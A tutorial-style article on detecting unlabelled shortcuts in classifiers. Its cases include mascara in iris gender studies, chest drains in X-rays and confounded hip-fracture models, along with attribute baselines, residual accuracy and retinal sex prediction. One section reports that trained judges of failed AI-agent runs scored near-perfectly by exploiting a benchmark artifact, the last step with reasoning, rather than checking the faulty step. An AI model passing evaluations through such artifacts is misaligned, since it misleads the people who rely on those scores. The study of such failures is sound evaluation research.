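# Finding unlabelled shortcuts behind a model's near-perfect accuracy

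## What an unlabelled shortcut is

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Sometimes it scores well by relying on a property that accompanies the right answer in those examples but that nobody wanted it to learn. This is called a shortcut. If the dataset records the property, such as the hospital each X-ray came from, researchers can check for it fairly easily. An unlabelled shortcut is one that the dataset doesn't record. Research on predicting gender from photographs of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, provides a clear example because someone later went back and recorded the property.

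### Gender from the iris

From 2007 on, several groups reported that a classifier could tell men from women by the texture of the iris in near-infrared photographs. Their accuracies ranged from about 47%, no better than chance, to 96.67%. None of the groups described how men's and women's irises differ.

Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, noticed that most of the highest figures came from studies that let photographs of the same person fall into both the training data and the test data. A model can then do well by recognising the person. They ran the same experiment on two versions of a dataset. In the version with several pictures per eye, where people could turn up on both sides, average accuracy was 77%. In the version with one picture per eye it was 61%. (The two versions hold different pictures, so the 16 points are not a clean measure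 of the overlap alone.)

They then checked the images by eye for mascara or eyeliner and found it in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. Makeup can affect even a model that is supposed to use only the iris, because the software that cuts out the iris and masks the parts covered by lids and lashes is imperfect and leaves some darkened lashes in the image. A simple threshold on average brightness separated men from women with makeup more than 60% of the time, but it was right only about half the time when the women wore no makeup. Kuehlkamp and colleagues also trained a network on only the mask, the black-and-white outline of what the software had cut away. It reached about 60% accuracy, roughly the same as networks trained on the iris pixels. When no person appeared in both the training and test images, the best average accuracy they obtained from the cut-out iris was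 66%, while networks given the whole eye reached around 80%.

A year later Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, tried to find where in the image the signal was, using a larger set of 6,240 images of 2,005 people. They masked the parts of the iris image that lids and lashes tend to cover, and trained new networks on what remained. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 56.8%, and to 53.4% when they kept only the pixels that are almost never covered. To check whether accuracy fell only because a smaller picture holds less information, they compared the iris with a region of similar area that was mostly not iris, and the non-iris region gave higher accuracy. Photographs that included the skin, lids and lashes around the eye gave about 80%.

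When Kuehlkamp and Bowyer left women wearing cosmetics out of the training data, the accuracy of their fine-tuned network on these wider photographs fell from 80.8% to 69.0%. Leaving out the women without cosmetics lowered it only to 77.5%. Part of the larger drop may come from the test set, which still included women wearing makeup, whom the network had never seen in training. Since 69% is well above chance, makeup is probably not the only thing around the eye that differs between men and women. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun, 2026), a survey of prediction from the eye region, similarly places the gender signal largely in the eyelids, eyebrows and skin, and still lists cosmetics as a confounder.

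Anyone could see the mascara in the original photographs, but the dataset had no column for it, so nobody could compare accuracy on photographs with and without mascara.

### The terms

A *cue* is any property of the input that carries information about the label, whether or not a model uses it. Mascara and eyebrow shape are both cues in the iris data. A *known attribute* is a property that the dataset records for each example, such as age, scanner or topic. An *unlabelled cue* is a cue that the dataset does not record.

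A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset and that the model uses, but that is not what the task is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that most later work cites, uses the word slightly differently, for the decision rule that relies on the cue. It defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

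Researchers usually measure a model's performance by randomly dividing the labelled examples into a *training set*, which the model learns from, and a *test set*, which they hold out for scoring. *Accuracy* is the share of test examples that the model gets right. It can mislead when one answer is rare. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a medical image model on a collection in which 0.4% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. A model that always answered "no" would be 99.6% accurate on that collection. Medical papers therefore tend to report the *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, while random guessing and always answering "no" both give 0.5.

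### What is easily mistaken for a shortcut

Duplicate records can be confused with shortcuts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, classes records that appear in both training and test data as leakage, which it distinguishes from shortcut learning. The iris data had both problems. A model that has memorised one woman's iris can't use that to classify other people, but it can use mascara to classify them. Splitting the data by person therefore removes the leakage but not the shortcut. The split requires no knowledge of what the model learned, only correct records of which images belong to which person. Those records can be wrong. According to *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (2018), a labelling error in one dataset prevented such a split and inflated a published accuracy of 87.33%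 for left irises.

A model may also have found a valid signal that people had missed. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, recall that networks can predict age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and can predict from knee X-rays how much pain a patient feels. But people miss shortcuts too. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) attributes the sensitivity of image models to camera settings and JPEG compression to their training data, where signs of both, which people do not notice, tend to accompany certain kinds of object. An expert's surprise therefore does not show whether a model relies on a shortcut.

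Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, which people choose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for land birds and waterbirds. Water in the background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify by the bird's own features, but it is the relevant evidence if the aim is to classify by habitat. Similarly, eyebrows are legitimate evidence for a system meant to predict gender from the eye region, but a shortcut for one presented as predicting it from the iris.

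A model may ignore a spurious correlation in its training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a spurious correlation as a fact about the data, and a shortcut as arising only when a model bases its decisions on one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so that any one of them predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where these cues disagreed. Two of the three types of network classified by colour almost without exception. When the correct label was defined by any other cue, their accuracy was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. Those networks therefore made no use of shape, even though it had predicted the label perfectly throughout training.

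### Present, encoded, used

A statement such as "the model relies on mascara" bundles together claims that need different evidence.

The cue is *present* if it is in the data and correlates with the label. One can check this without examining any particular model, either by counting, as Kuehlkamp and colleagues did with makeup, or by training a fresh model on inputs from which the content needed for the task has been removed. The second method is called a partial-input baseline, and the network given only the mask is an example. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) states that when such a baseline succeeds, it shows that a cue exists but not whether other models use it.

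The cue is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's internals, the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to answer. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some attribute from those numbers. A successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the attribute. Glocker and colleagues tested this inference on networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. They froze a network, replaced its final layer, and trained the new layer to predict the patient's race. The AUC was between 0.78 and 0.80 for the three racial groups. The same procedure gave 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a network with random weights, which had no task for which it could have been using race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result of this kind is necessary for showing use but not sufficient.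 *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models can also encode linguistic properties that their task does not need.

A model can encode a cue that nobody has labelled. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports that a model's internal representations separate images of benign skin lesions that contain a brightly coloured patch from the others, although no label mentions patches. But a probe needs labels to train on, so it cannot be the first tool for finding a cue that nobody has recorded.

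The cue is *used* if changing it changes the model's output. Showing this requires an intervention that alters the cue and leaves everything else in the input the same. Geirhos and colleagues tell the story of laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies the same logic to a language model by removing a property from its internals and measuring the effect on the main task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the finding from that line of work that how well a probe can read a property does not track how much the task depends on it.

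By this standard, the mascara studies give very strong evidence that the shortcut is present and somewhat weaker evidence that the models use it. The 2017 network was most accurate on women with makeup and least accurate on women without, as one would expect if it used the makeup. The comparisons between training groups also suggest that models use makeup, but each comparison changes the model along with the data. A more direct test would show one trained network the same eye with and without mascara and count how often the answer flips. The 2018 dataset includes 143 women photographed both ways, and Kuehlkamp and Bowyer used the pairs to build a training set.

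### Why the usual checks miss it

Suppose a model answers "woman" whenever it detects makeup and "man" otherwise. In a balanced dataset where 60% of the women and none of the men wear makeup, it gets every man and 60% of the women right, for an accuracy of 80%. If we hold out a random fifth of the data as a test set, about 60% of the women in it will wear makeup too, so the model will score about 80% again. The matching scores show only that the rule works for people drawn from the same pool. On a balanced test set where nobody wears makeup, the model's accuracy would drop to 50%.

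Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. A model could classify them by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and it would pass an ordinary held-out test with any of these rules. The simple network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

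Testing on data from elsewhere is better, though it works only if the cue behaves differently there. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations created by how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature on all the waterbird pictures, from correlations that exist in the world. The next collection will probably lack the signature, but a real-world cue such as mascara will still be there.

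Chest drains are a medical example of a cue that carries over from one dataset to another. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so its presence on an X-ray often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models to detect collapsed lungs on one public collection of X-rays. On test images from the same collection, the AUC was 0.85 when the positive cases had drains and 0.77 when they did not. On a collection from a different source, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. A single score for the second collection would have shown that the models did worse there, but not why.

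Comparing scores between groups like this is the standard way to look for problems, and it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes the current practice as splitting by recorded metadata such as age and sex, but the metadata doesn't record drains. To get their figures, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students label X-rays by hand until they had 300 collapsed lungs with drains. Before that, the only score available was for images with and without drains combined, an AUC of 0.81. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification and report performance differences of up to 20% on subsets that matter clinically.

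Even with labels, a gap between groups only suggests that the model uses the cue, since patients who need a drain may also have collapses that are easier to see. The labels themselves may be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues relied on automatic drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. When they checked five of these images by eye, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are reason to be cautious about small gaps. Where nobody has labelled the cue, the recorded attributes can still be the input to an attribute baseline. This predictor uses only those attributes, so it gives an idea of how much of the model's accuracy they could explain.

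## Measuring what the known attributes leave unexplained

If an attribute baseline scores nearly as well as the model, the known attributes could account for most of the model's accuracy. If the baseline scores far worse, the rest of the model's accuracy probably comes from something else.

### The comparison

Researchers train the strongest baseline they can to predict labels from the known attributes of the training examples, then score it on the same test examples as the model. The model's accuracy minus the baseline's is the *unexplained accuracy*. They then repeat the comparison within groups of examples that share the same attribute values.

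The baseline should use every attribute in the dataset, including unpromising ones such as the width of the image file, and a flag for each missing value. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover attributes from intensive-care records, and many of the easiest to recover were missing-value flags. The baseline should exclude columns that staff filled in after they knew the label, because these may repeat it.

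Subtracting one total from another does not show whether the model and the baseline succeed on the same examples. Two more numbers do. *Gains* are the share of test examples that the model gets right and the baseline gets wrong. *Losses* are the share that the model gets wrong and the baseline gets right. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, which leaves

unexplained accuracy = gains − losses.

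*Residual accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the examples the baseline gets wrong. It equals the gains divided by the baseline's error rate.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, half benign and half malignant, with 99% accuracy. A baseline that uses only age, sex, clinic and camera gets 65% right, so the unexplained accuracy is 34 points. The model makes only 100 mistakes, so losses (photographs that only the baseline gets right) are between 0 and 1 point, and gains (photographs that only the model gets right) are between 34 and 35 points. The baseline gets 3,500 photographs wrong, and the model gets at least 3,400 of those right, so the residual accuracy is at least 97%.

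### The same example in bits

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much a predictor reveals about the label. Information theory offers a finer one, the bit, which is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a balanced label, and a predictor that errs equally often on both classes with error rate *e*, the prediction carries

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*) bits.

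The baseline's error rate of 0.35 corresponds to about 0.07 bits of information about the label, and the model's error rate of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.92 bits. The attributes and the model's predictions together carry at least as much information about the label as the predictions alone. So if the attributes supply 0.07 bits, the predictions must add at least 0.85 bits for someone who already knows the attributes.

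This calculation assumes that the attributes reveal no more than the baseline's yes-or-no guess, but they might reveal more. Suppose the attributes determine the diagnosis for 30% of the patients and are useless for the other 70%. The best possible baseline would still score 65% (all of the 30%, plus half of the 70% by guessing), but the attributes would carry 0.30 bits. That is the most they can carry if no baseline could beat 65%. It would leave at least 0.62 bits for the predictions to add, which is less than in the first calculation but still large.

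### What follows from a large remainder

If 65% is close to the best that anyone could do with these attributes, a model that scores 99% must use other information, but it may still rely on the attributes. For example, two hospitals might each stick a small marker on every X-ray. Hospital A puts it on the left for sick patients and on the right for healthy ones, and hospital B does the opposite. If half the patients at each hospital are sick, a baseline that uses only the hospital scores 50%, and a model that uses both the hospital and the side of the marker scores 100%. The model's unexplained accuracy is 50 points and its residual accuracy is 100%, even though it has to identify the hospital to interpret the marker.

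The accuracy that the known attributes leave unexplained does not necessarily come from a shortcut, because a model that had properly learned to recognise skin cancer would leave the same amount unexplained.

### Comparing like with like

The baseline gives the same prediction to all patients who share every known attribute. A model that used only those attributes would do the same, so its AUC within such a group would be 0.5. Few datasets have enough examples to form these groups exactly. Researchers can instead build a matched test set, in which the examples with the condition and those without it have similar attributes.

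*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) compares a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays with a baseline that used no image, only hospital variables such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The network had an AUC of 0.78, and the baseline had 0.89. The hospital variables were therefore more than enough to account for the network's score, though this alone doesn't show that the network relied on them.

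They then took the 207 test X-rays with fractures and set them against about as many without. When they picked the X-rays without fractures at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex left it at 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables, which also included weight relative to height, pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. When they matched on the hospital variables too, it dropped to 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.58. With the known attributes balanced, the network did no better than guessing. (Matching may also make a test set harder in other ways, since it favours healthy patients who resemble injured ones.)

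Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a better hip fracture model by William Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The known attributes therefore cannot explain its performance, but there were fewer of them to match on, and an unrecorded hospital variable could still contribute to it.

When attributes take many values, a statistical test can replace the matching. Spisak (2022) describes two such tests in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. The *full confounder test* checks whether the model's predictions are still associated with the label when the attribute is held fixed. If they are, the attribute is not the model's only source of information. The *partial confounder test* checks whether the predictions are still associated with the attribute when the label is held fixed. It shuffles the attribute among the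 examples in a way that preserves its relation to the label, then checks whether the predictions are more closely associated with the real attribute than with the shuffled copies. If they are, the attribute's relation to the label does not fully explain its relation to the predictions.

A model can depend on an attribute without being driven entirely by it, so the two tests complement each other. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank brain scans, runs both. Neither test measures how much the attributes leave unexplained. With a 99% accurate model and a large test set, the full test will almost always find that the attributes don't fully explain the model's predictions, which the gains already showed. Spisak also points out that no test of this type works for every possible distribution of the data, so each has to assume something about how the variables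 relate.

### Judges of failed AI runs

*Auditing Failure Attribution* applies residual accuracy to benchmarks for debugging AI agents, which use a language model to work through a task step by step. When a run fails, a second language model, the judge, reads the log and identifies the step or agent that caused the failure. A high score should mean that the judge checked the faulty step against the rest of the run, so the audit compares judges with simple predictors that cannot make this check.

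The audit defines residual accuracy as the judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong. The arithmetic is the same as above, but the predictor is given a fragment of the input, such as the words of a single step or the position of each step in the log, while an attribute baseline is given none of it. The difference matters because a fragment can contain real evidence. The audit acknowledges that a careful reader may be able to spot a mistake from the text of the faulty step alone.

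The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on three benchmarks. DVD and EVA are video-analysis systems whose logs are both part of the Who&When Pro benchmark.

| Benchmark | Simple predictor | Runs | Both right | Gains | Losses | Both wrong | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj | Sees the words of one step at a time | 163 | 36 | 46 | 46 | 35 | 56.8% |
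| Who&When Pro (DVD) | Always names the last step | 168 | 84 | 27 | 39 | 18 | 60.0% |
| Who&When Pro (EVA) | Always names the last step | 748 | 399 | 2 | 1 | 346 | 0.6% |
| Aegis | Blames every agent | 600 | 0 | 124 | 9 | 467 | 21.0% |

On AFTraj, the judge (GPT-4.1) and the predictor each get 82 runs right, so the unexplained accuracy is zero. But they are both right on only 36 runs. The predictor does better on errors that researchers planted (65.7% against 48.1%), and the judge does better on errors that the agents made themselves (54.5% against 20.0%). These differences happen to cancel out given this benchmark's mix of the two kinds of error.

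The DVD row shows why losses need reporting too. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy is 60%, but it misses 39 errors that always naming the last step would find, and its overall accuracy is 7.1 points lower than that rule's. On EVA, its accuracy is 53.6% but its residual accuracy is almost zero, because it named the last step in 744 of the 748 runs. On Aegis, the rule is so rarely right that removing the cases it gets right barely changes GPT-4.1's accuracy, which goes from 20.7% to a residual 21.0%.

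Residual accuracy also stops working when the simple predictor is nearly perfect. Who&When Pro includes 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. A classifier that looked at each step separately found the faulty one in all 311, so there were no runs left on which to compute residual accuracy. The written reasoning in the logs also reveals the faulty step. Who&When Pro created the failures by instructing the agent to err at one step and then letting it continue, and ALFAgent's logs contain no written reasoning after that step. The rule "name the last step with reasoning" is right in 310 of the 311 runs.

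The audit trained two small language models on these labels, twice each, and all four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on held-out runs. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. To see what the trained judges had learned, the audit filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error unchanged. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The separate-step classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning ends, also lost 9.0, so distraction by the extra text probably explains only a small part of the trained judges' drop.

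### How attributes can look weaker than they are

A baseline that makes poor use of the known attributes leaves too much of the model's accuracy unexplained, which makes the model appear to use more information beyond those attributes than it does.

One cause is a baseline that is too simple. In the ALFAgent logs, a classifier that was told only whether each step had reasoning, and that scored every step separately, found 8.4% of the errors. Comparing the steps to find the last one with reasoning uses the same cue and finds 99.7%. With recorded attributes, a baseline is usually too simple because it adds up the effect of each attribute and so misses combinations, like the hospital and the side of the marker in the invented example.

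The remedy is to try several kinds of predictor, including some that can learn combinations of attributes, such as ensembles of decision trees, and to choose between them without using the test examples. It also helps to try smaller sets of attributes, because extra attributes can make a predictor worse in practice, though they would never make an ideal one worse. Badgeley and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 for hospital variables alone and, elsewhere in the paper, 0.87 for hospital and patient variables together, although the margins of error overlap.

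If the attributes have few possible values, you can run a stricter check by grouping test examples that share every attribute value into cells and predicting the most common label in each cell. Any rule based only on the attributes must give every example in a cell the same answer, so no such rule can score higher on those examples. If 60 of the 100 people in a cell are sick, the rule can get at most 60 right. If the model beats this ceiling, its advantage can't be due to a weak baseline. The check is useless when most cells hold a single example, because the ceiling is then close to 100%.

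Errors in the recorded attributes can inflate the unexplained accuracy. Suppose a model predicts the label only from whether the patient is over 60, which it can tell perfectly from the image, and this rule is right for 90% of patients. The dataset's record of this attribute is wrong for a random 20% of patients. The baseline is right when the record and the rule are both right (72% of patients) or both wrong (2%), so it scores 74%. This leaves 16 points unexplained, although the model uses only a known attribute.

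More data would measure this 16-point gap more precisely but would not shrink it. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found the same problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that adding a new measure to existing ones improves the prediction of an outcome. When the new measure adds nothing, researchers can still wrongly conclude that it does in close to 100% of cases, and this error rate is highest when samples are large and the existing measures are moderately reliable. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that researchers use the same statistical test to control for a confounder, so the warning applies there too.

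Coarse records have a similar effect. Badgeley and colleagues reduced each variable to two values and estimated missing data. Adding the X-ray to the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. Some of that rise may come from the image supplying detail that the two-valued variables lacked, such as the patient's exact age.

To check for wrong or coarse records, someone can consult the original files for a random sample of the test examples, correct the attributes, and rescore the baseline on that sample. In the invented case, correcting the ages would raise the baseline from 74% to 90% and close the gap. The baseline should use finer values where they exist.

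Small groups are harder to handle. A baseline can't learn from a handful of X-rays how a rare scanner relates to the label, and comparisons within small groups are too noisy to be conclusive. On AFTraj, the predictor given one step at a time was 45.7 points more accurate on planted errors than on natural ones. But every coding failure in the test was planted, so part of the gap might come from differences between coding and other tasks. Restricting the comparison to one type of task left 68 failures and a gap of 12.5 points (95% interval −11.6 to 36.8), which is compatible with no gap or with one nearly as large as before.

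Training the baseline on half the data and then on all of it can show whether it needs more examples. If its accuracy is still rising, it has not yet learned all it can from the attributes. Merging rare values gives each group more examples. In their analysis of intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped values shared by fewer than 100 patients. But merging also makes the attributes coarser, so it helps to report the baseline with and without it.

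### Which attributes could a model exploit?

A baseline trained on all the attributes together gives a single score, so it doesn't show which ones matter. It can also include attributes that have no effect on the input. Suppose a patient's insurance status predicts the diagnosis but doesn't affect the X-ray. A model that sees only the X-ray can't be using insurance status, so any accuracy it adds to the baseline makes the estimate of unexplained accuracy too low.

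Drenkow and colleagues address both points with a procedure called G-AUDIT, which gives each attribute two scores before anyone trains a model for the task. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. Both are based on mutual information, the quantity measured in bits above, rescaled to allow for chance and for the number of categories. An attribute identical to the label has a utility of 1. To score detectability, G-AUDIT divides the dataset into parts and predicts the attribute for each part with a network trained on the others, so that every example contributes to the score.

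They applied this to 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height and width in the table are those of the original files. Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions before training the networks, but the networks could still recover the original size. The researchers suggest that size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. It is hard to judge by eye which attributes a network can detect. For example, networks can predict race from medical images.

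The utilities are small, but an attribute with a small utility can still hurt a model's performance. To estimate how much, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained a model at each setting, then tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. With a mark about as informative as year or image size, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real attributes are less visible and their relationship to the label seldom reverses completely. But it shows that a model can rely on an attribute that would be a very poor baseline by itself.

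Detectability needs to be measured separately from what the label explains, as the same group showed in an earlier version of the method. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) invented an attribute that did not exist in the images. They assigned it at random, but more often to malignant lesions, and trained networks to predict it. The networks did well above chance because they had learned to recognise malignant lesions. When Pavlak and colleagues separated out what the label explained, the effect disappeared.

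This correction is appropriate when the condition affects the input, as a disease affects an image. When the input helps to cause the outcome, as illness and injury cause death in intensive care, the correction can make unrelated attributes appear related. Drenkow and colleagues leave it out in such cases. In their example, patients who died without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease than those who died with wounds, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

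Attributes that score high on both measures may be shortcuts, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether they are. Age, for example, is a legitimate risk factor for skin cancer. Low scores don't rule out a shortcut, because G-AUDIT scores each attribute separately. In the invented example of the two hospitals, hospital and marker side would each have a utility of zero, although together they determine the label. A baseline trained on all the attributes jointly could detect this relationship.

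### Choosing among many labels

Some datasets record dozens of attributes, many of which overlap or have no effect on the input. Controlling for all of them leaves too few examples for each combination of values. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) proposes a way to pick out the attributes that matter. Its running example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, in a dataset that also records attributes such as camera type and the patient's medical history.

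Their method first drops any attribute that is no longer associated with the diagnosis among patients who are alike in every other recorded respect. It then tests whether the photograph still varies with each remaining attribute among patients who also have the same diagnosis. A high-sugar diet can lead to the disease but doesn't otherwise change how the retina looks, so it fails this second test. Camera quality passes because it affects the photograph whatever the diagnosis.

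The second test is hard to run on raw images because such tests lose power when the data have many dimensions. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half the data to predict all the recorded attributes from the image. They then run the test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the image.

Zheng and Makar tried the method on artificial pictures of birds. Two recorded attributes, the background and some black patches imitating camera faults, affected the picture and were correlated with the type of bird. Ten others were related to the type of bird but did not affect the picture. The method picked exactly the right two attributes in all 10 runs. When the second test used raw images, it found both in only one run and just one of them in the other nine. These conditions favoured the method, because the data were built to fit its assumptions and the recorded attributes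 included the real shortcuts.

The method cannot find a shortcut that is missing from the list, because both tests check only the recorded attributes, one by one. The network that summarises the image does not help, because it is trained only to predict the listed attributes and does not have to preserve anything else. The method may still select a recorded attribute that accompanies the missing cue, much as image height seems to stand in for the camera in the skin lesion data. That would be a useful hint, but only if such an attribute is on the list. An attribute baseline also lacks the missing cue, but the accuracy a model gets from that cue still counts towards the remainder, unless the known attributes predict the same labels.

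## When unexplained accuracy points to a hidden cue

A model that is right 99% of the time when the best attribute baseline is right 65% of the time may have learned the task, or it may be using a shortcut. The argument for a shortcut has four steps:

1. The model predicts the label almost perfectly on examples it has not seen.
2. The known attributes cannot support that accuracy.
3. The evidence that the task is meant to measure cannot support it either.
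4. So the model is using a cue that nobody recorded.

Clean test data, with no person or record in both the training and test sets, justifies step 1, and a strong attribute baseline justifies step 2. Strictly, the argument also requires that the attributes and the intended evidence can't explain the accuracy even when combined, since two weak sources of information can be strong together.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Hardly anyone can measure how much accuracy the intended evidence could support, because that would take a model known to use nothing else. In practice, people point out that experts can't do the task or that nobody knows of a mechanism. Both points reflect what humans currently know, and the evidence may still be there.

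Label errors sometimes give better evidence of a hidden cue. If doctors mislabelled a random 10% of the photographs in a dataset, a model that detected the disease perfectly would agree with the labels only 90% of the time. A model that agrees with them 99% of the time must be getting information about the doctors' mistakes from something other than the disease. This inference holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to how the lesions look. If the doctors always mistake one kind of harmless mole for cancer, a model can learn the same mistake from how those moles look.

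### Sex from the retina

The main objection to step 3 is that models find real signals that people miss. The usual example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex both on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British research collection, and on 999 patients from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. Eye doctors had not known that sex could be predicted from these photographs. Anyone who applied the four steps would have concluded that the networks were exploiting some accident of how the photographs were taken.

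That conclusion wasn't absurd at the time, because both groups of test patients came from the same two sources as the training data. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other groups have since come close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 using only UK Biobank, and *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.80 in a mixed population of patients. In 2026, *The German National Cohort* reported that models trained on a large new collection did about as well as the earlier ones.

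A quirk of one clinic or camera could not produce all of these results, but a cue found in women's photographs everywhere could, as mascara might in photographs of the iris. Korot's test data included one photograph of a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The model predicted the genetic sex, as it would if it used anatomy. A cue like makeup would more likely match the recorded sex, but a single photograph is very weak evidence.

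Nobody has fully explained what the networks pick up. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) made the most careful attempt in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then used maps of the regions that influenced its answers to list many possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They tested these on 100 new photographs and retested those that held up on another 400. They report five differences, each between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. For example, in men the area around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) was darker, and the blood vessels had more branches.

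Those are small. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart, its AUC is

Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The largest of the five differences, 0.299, gives an AUC of about 0.58. If the five features were independent within each sex, they would together be worth one feature whose *d* is the square root of the sum of their squares. That comes to 0.55, for an AUC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, because three of the five measure the same network of vessels. An AUC of 0.97 would take a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations.

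Another group got further with measurements based on clinical knowledge, such as the colour around the disc, the disc's shape and the path of the vessels. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 for these measurements in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the responsible features as elusive.

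On patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, Korot's model was right for 85.4% of the photographs with a healthy fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, and for 69.4% of those with disease there. This gap is consistent with the model using the anatomy of the fovea, although diseased eyes were also less like the mostly healthy eyes it was trained on. The model was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because they could not see the main structures well enough. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that networks detect variations in brightness too subtle for people to see, but it could also happen if part of the signal lay outside the anatomy.

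Given the replications, a real difference between men's and women's retinas is the more likely explanation for most of the accuracy. But the features identified so far reach only 0.78, well short of the model's 0.97.

### Taking the evidence away

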